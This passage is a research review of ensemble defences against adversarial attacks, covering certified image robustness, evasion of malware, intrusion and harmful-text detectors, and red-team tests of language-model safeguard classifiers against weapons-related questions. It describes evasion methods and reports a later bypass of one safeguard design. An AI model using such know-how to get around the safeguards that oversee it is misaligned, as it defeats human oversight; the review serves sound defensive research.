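The newest ensemble method, *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026), trains five networks at different noise levels on the softened predictions of teacher networks. It then merges them by a weighted average or by a geometric median, which limits the influence of outlying members. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the best version certified 51% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 37% for a single smoothed network and 46% for SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble (*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*). On TinyImageNet at radius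 0.3, the corresponding figures were 26%, 13% and 18%. CEAR took about five times as long to run as the single network.

These gains are large partly because the baseline is low. Yang and colleagues' single network, also a ResNet-110 trained with noise, certified 47.4% at radius 0.5, and their DRT ensemble reached 60.2%. At radius 1, DRT certified 39.5%, while CEAR's best result at any noise level was 25%. CEAR, published in 2026, therefore does not improve on the best CIFAR-10 results from 2021.

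Other recent work improves the single classifier instead. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove noise from each copy before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to better handle such a denoiser's output, and reports gains of 2.7% and 3.8% over the previous best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.75 and 1. Pooling may be compatible with this approach, since Horváth and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 36.8% to 45.8% by combining four older denoisers with one classifier.

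### How far the certificates reach

An ℓ2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The certificates are useful at the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in ℓ2. DRT certifies 60.2% of images, close to the 61.6% that the ℓ2-trained network of Maini and colleagues kept under attack, and no future attack within that budget can lower the certified figure. The usual ℓ∞ budget is much harder to cover. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. At radius 1.75, the DRT ensemble certifies 24.1% of images, while the best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Part of this gap arises because the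 ℓ2 certificate also covers many perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, well beyond the largest radii in these studies.

Other norms need other kinds of noise and separate certificates. Averaging helps there too. Using three members instead of one raised the share of ImageNet images certified against changes to any three values from 30.8% to 39.0%. But none of these certificates covers the spatial and colour attacks that defeated networks trained on several norms.

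## Tests on malware, network intrusion, text and language-model safeguards

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small photographs and handwritten digits, which few people have any reason to attack. Spammers, malware authors and network intruders have reason to evade the detectors they face, many of which already combine several classifiers. On security data, as on images, plain ensembles are about as easy to evade as single classifiers. Adversarial training helps more, but researchers have mostly tested it against attacks used in training. Results for text and language-model safeguards are more favourable to pooling.

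### How these fields differ from images

An image stays valid whatever happens to its pixel values, but changing a program or a network connection can easily break it. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) sorts the features of a network connection by how much control an attacker has over them. The attacker can set some directly, and others are calculated from those. The rest are either outside the attacker's control or depend on the individual packets. An attack that changes every feature freely may therefore produce values that no real traffic could have. A modified malicious program must still run and do harm, so attacks tend to add data in places that the program ignores.

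Text comes in whole letters and words, so an attacker can't change a word by a small fraction. The edited text must also keep its meaning, which no norm measures. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that misspell words, replace them with synonyms or rephrase sentences. A rephrased sentence may share hardly any words with the original, so a small perturbation budget would exclude it even though a reader would understand it the same way.

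Real attackers also tend to know less than the white-box attacker assumed in image benchmarks. Often they see only whether the detector blocked an input, and must search for one that passes by submitting version after version. Each query takes time and may expose them, so a defence can be useful even if it only makes the search longer.

Most of these studies report the attack success rate, the percentage of adversarial examples that evade the detector, so lower figures are better for the defender.

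### Ensembles of security detectors

CARE is a test platform for security classifiers. Its main experiments use the datasets CICIDS2017 (network intrusions), Bodmas (malware), CICAndMal2017 (traffic from Android apps) and TwitterSpam (links posted on Twitter). It compares nine single classifiers with an ensemble of neural networks, an ensemble of decision trees and a mixed ensemble of both.

The fullest results are for CICIDS2017. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for some of the detectors. ZOO estimates gradients from changes in the detector's scores. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the detector's final classification. They start from an input that already passes as harmless and move it towards the malicious original, keeping it on the harmless side of the decision boundary.

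| Detector | ZOO | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.74 | 99.74 | 99.74 | 99.74 |
| Random forest | 13.69 | 97.93 | 97.93 | 97.93 |
| XGBoost | 21.96 | 87.86 | 97.67 | 97.67 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.32 | 65.12 | 76.56 | 99.48 |
| Neural-network ensemble | 39.20 | 57.62 | 65.61 | 98.45 |
| Tree ensemble | 50.85 | 99.74 | 99.74 | 99.74 |
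| Mixed ensemble | 49.75 | 96.64 | 96.64 | 96.64 |

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump succeeded against the tree and mixed ensembles at least 96% of the time. They succeeded less often against the neural-network ensemble, but PGD, which uses that ensemble's gradients, succeeded 98.45% of the time. For each of the 12 detectors, single or pooled, the best attack succeeded between 96.6% and 99.7% of the time. The mixed ensemble had the lowest rate, one percentage point below XGBoost's.

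Random forests and XGBoost are themselves ensembles of decision trees. ZOO succeeded against the random forest only 14% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for a single tree, so a test using ZOO alone would have made the forest look much more robust. That advantage almost disappeared under the two attacks that use only the model's final answers.

Zhang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that takes a weighted sum of the perturbations from several standard attacks. It tunes the weights to the target with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next weights. A mixture of ZOO and a similar method succeeded against the ensembles more than half the time on every dataset. A version that built its examples on substitute models also had an average success rate above 50% on CICIDS2017.

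These rates are lower than 96% because the mixture did not include the two strongest attacks. The attack adapts to the target only by tuning its components. Tramèr and colleagues tested image defences more rigorously by redesigning the attack itself for each defence.

### Training security detectors on several attacks

CARE also tests the avg and max strategies, which train on several attacks at once, on security data. Its own method, robust ensemble adversarial training, gives each attack a weight in training and searches for the weights that maximise union accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on six attacks and then ran the adaptive attack. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that failed to evade each detector:

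| Dataset | Avg | Max | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 4.91 | 3.88 | 98.19 |
| Bodmas | 14.71 | 0.60 | 90.99 |
| TwitterSpam | 38.70 | 45.25 | 82.34 |
| CICAndMal2017 | 48.70 | 55.25 | 83.34 |

On CICIDS2017, the avg and max detectors withstood five of the six attacks at least 98% of the time. Both failed against the sixth, even though they had trained on it. That attack alters a few influential features. An average over the six attacks would have hidden this weakness. Tuning the weights removed the weakness with little apparent downside.

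However, the adaptive attack was no stronger than the strongest of the six attacks it was built from. In all 12 cases, the detector's score against it equals, to two decimal places, the detector's lowest score against any one of the six. An attacker who chose the best of the six for each example could do more damage. The detectors had also trained on all six, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform against new attacks.

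The results for the last two datasets, CICAndMal2017 and TwitterSpam, have a further problem. Each adaptive score is based on six scores for individual attacks, which makes 18 per dataset. All 18 scores for CICAndMal2017 differ from the matching TwitterSpam scores by a whole number of points, such as 86.44 against 76.44. Separate measurements would almost never produce that pattern, so the figures for both datasets need checking before anyone relies on them.

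Most of these experiments change features instead of real files or traffic. In a separate test, attacks that edited real Windows programs cut one neural network's detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbation budgets treat all features as equally hard to change, which is rarely true in security.

### Transferred attacks on intrusion detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports a larger experiment that compares plain ensembles with adversarial training on the same data, 6.3 million records of network connections that include twenty kinds of intrusion. Alatawi used eight standard attacks to generate adversarial examples on one neural network, then tested them on other detectors. The attacker knows nothing about the defences, so this is a static transfer test.

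| Detectors | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Fifteen classifiers without a defence | 56% |
| Ensemble, majority vote | 60% |
| Ensemble, combined probabilities | 55% |
| Ensemble, merged by a further classifier | 52% |
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 25% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 3% |

The paper's abstract puts the share of adversarial examples that the classifiers missed at 41%, but 56% fits the other results better. The classifiers detected 87% of ordinary intrusions on average. Their detection rate fell to 67% when the test set also included adversarial examples, which made up 47% of the malicious records. A drop that large means they must have missed about 56% of the adversarial examples.

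The same calculation for LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another, gives an attack success rate of only about 25%. All three plain ensembles included LightGBM, yet attacks evaded them more than twice as often as LightGBM alone. The other members evidently outweighed it, much as the PGD-trained network did in the summed ensemble of Devvrit and colleagues.

The adversarially trained ensemble consists entirely of LightGBM models, which makes the drop from 25% to 3% a poor measure of what pooling adds. The 25% is an average over many kinds of classifier, some of them weak. Alatawi also scores each detector with a robustness index:

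(balanced accuracy + F1 score − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy is the average detection rate over the classes, and the F1 score combines missed detections with false alarms. Both have a maximum of 1. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model scored 0.95, so its shortfalls on the three components add up to about 0.15, and its attack success rate almost certainly did not exceed 16%. The ensemble scored 0.98. Pooling therefore lowered the attack success rate by at most 13 percentage points, and probably by less.

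Even the 3% depends on favourable conditions. The ensemble trained on examples from the same eight attacks as in the test, run on the same network with the same settings. A second classifier identified which attack had produced an example 97% of the time and was almost never wrong for four of the attacks. The ensemble may therefore have learned to recognise traces of these attacks that an attacker using another network or other settings might not leave. The attacks also changed features rather than packets, and Alatawi describes the results as specific to this transfer setting.

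Robustness varied widely between attacks. PGD evaded the plain ensembles 98% of the time, and adversarial training reduced this to 5%. One optimisation-based attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained classifiers (39%) than against the plain ensembles (9%). The adversarially trained ensemble stopped every attack except ZOO, which succeeded 27% of the time.

### Random choices among feature subsets

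Randomised ensembles did poorly on images when the attacker knew every member. Security systems can often keep the members secret, so randomness may work better there. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) proposes RESSAP, a defence for this setting.

1. Start with a trained classifier. Measure how much its accuracy drops when the values of each feature are shuffled, and how much it changes when a little noise is added.
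2. Rank the features by importance, by stability under noise and by the sum of the two scores.
3. Choose subsets of top-ranked features, ranging in size from a single feature to all of them.
4. Train one member on each subset, with noise added to the data.
5. For each query, pick about a third of the members at random and add up their probabilities.

The only test uses artificial data: 600 points with ten features, labelled by whether the point lies further from the origin than the median. The attacker sees only the predicted class and uses a binary search along different directions to find the nearest point that passes as harmless. These are the results in per cent:

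| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 94.2 | 100 |
| RESSAP | 96.5 | 32.49 |
| Without random choice of members | 96.5 | 35.63 |
| Without added noise in training | 97.2 | 36.80 |
| Without feature selection | 91.7 | 51.45 |

The random choice accounted for only three points of the improvement but had a larger effect on the number of queries. RESSAP needed more queries than the single classifier in 78% of cases, compared with 66% when the choice of members was fixed.

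The attack was not adaptive. Its binary search relies on the same input always getting the same answer, so one unusual answer can send it in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about the randomness could repeat each query and take the majority answer. If an input gets its usual answer 80% of the time, a single query is wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. This kind of randomness therefore increases the number of queries by a modest factor, which matters only where queries are limited or likely to be noticed.

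The subsets also overlap heavily. Those drawn from the same ranking all contain its top feature, so an attacker who can change that feature affects every member trained on those subsets. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may not reflect real applications and that they have not compared RESSAP with other robust designs.

### Harmful text

The strongest evidence for plain pooling in this group comes from text. Chai and colleagues combine five language classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT). A large language model rephrases each message several times, all five classifiers score every version, and the detector averages the scores. If an attacker has found a wording that fools the classifiers, the rephrased versions will often not share its peculiarities.

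They support the design with a theorem. If N is the number of rephrased versions, and one classifier's score for a message with a given meaning has variance σ² and an average that lies δ on the correct side of the threshold, the averaged answer is right with a probability of at least

1 − σ² / [ (N + 1) δ² ]

If σ and δ are equal, the formula guarantees nothing for a single message, but 90% for a message with nine rephrased versions. Like the voting theorems, the 90% figure assumes unrelated errors. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3, the guarantee falls to 63%. Some correlation is likely, since every rephrasing starts from the attacker's text.

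The tests cover three datasets: 998 comments for hate speech, 6,425 tweets for rumours and 10,319 forum posts for extremist content. The researchers assume an attacker who knows the detector. They use four published attacks, one each for characters, words and sentences and one that combines levels. These are the attack success rates on the rumour data, in per cent:

| Detector | Characters | Words | Sentences | Combined |
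|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.86 | 58.28 | 43.60 | 74.95 |
| BERT with rephrasing | 16.02 | 16.36 | 23.34 | 31.91 |
| Five members with rephrasing | 12.08 | 15.22 | 14.95 | 19.68 |

Rephrasing lowers the worst-case success rate by 43 points. The extra members lower it by another 12, which brings it below the 24.43% of the best earlier ensemble in the comparison.

The complete system also adjusts the weight of each score and trains both the members and the weighting on adversarial examples. Chai and colleagues trained it on three of the attacks and tested it on the fourth, the combined attack, which succeeded 13.2% of the time. The success rate rose to 16.8% without adversarial training, and to between 23.1% and 31.8% with only one member. For this unseen attack, having several members mattered more than adversarial training, unlike in most of the image experiments. A plausible reason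 is that text attacks have to search through whole words and sentences, so they cannot shift every member's output slightly at once as an image attack can.

Although the attacker is assumed to know the detector, none of the four attacks was designed for it, so they are not strictly adaptive. An attack that accounted for the rephrasing would be a harder test.

### Safeguards for language models

Developers also place classifiers around language models to block dangerous requests and answers. These classifiers can miss a harmful exchange or refuse a legitimate one, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) treats the balance between these errors as the main constraint on its design. How a system combines its classifiers affects this balance. If any of five classifiers can block an exchange, and each wrongly flags a different 0.1% of legitimate exchanges, the system refuses 0.5% of them. Requiring two classifiers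 to agree before blocking an exchange reduces wrong refusals, but the system then misses a harmful exchange if either one fails to flag it.

One alternative is to use a router that sends each conversation to suitable specialist classifiers. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a system, RouteGuard, and a benchmark of 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories of unsafe content. RouteGuard identified specific threats better than strong existing safeguards and also did better on data from outside the benchmark. A fixed benchmark does not show how well the router works when someone is trying to mislead it.

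Anthropic has tested combined safeguards against people who adapt to them. Its first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it caused about 19 more refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations (0.38 percentage points) and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with newer ones. Human testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An approach counted as a high-risk failure if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

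| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for requests, one for answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

A single classifier that saw the whole exchange had half the failure rate of two classifiers that each saw part of it, though it cost about 50% more to run. The failure counts are small, so the difference could be due to chance. At the two-classifier system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four failures on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

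In the third design, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. The failure rate was no better than with one classifier, but the system cost 5.4 times less to run. More than half of that saving came from an updated model rather than from using two classifiers.

The final system replaces the first stage with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. It then judges the flagged exchanges by combining a probe with a separate classifier. On fixed test examples, the two appear to pick up different signs of harm, so combining them can be more robust than using either alone. The whole system used one-fortieth of the computation of the single classifier for the whole exchange, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

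In more than 1,700 hours of testing, the final system was the most robust of those that Cunningham and colleagues evaluated. No tester found an approach that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Paid testers also found no such approach for the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the paid programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.
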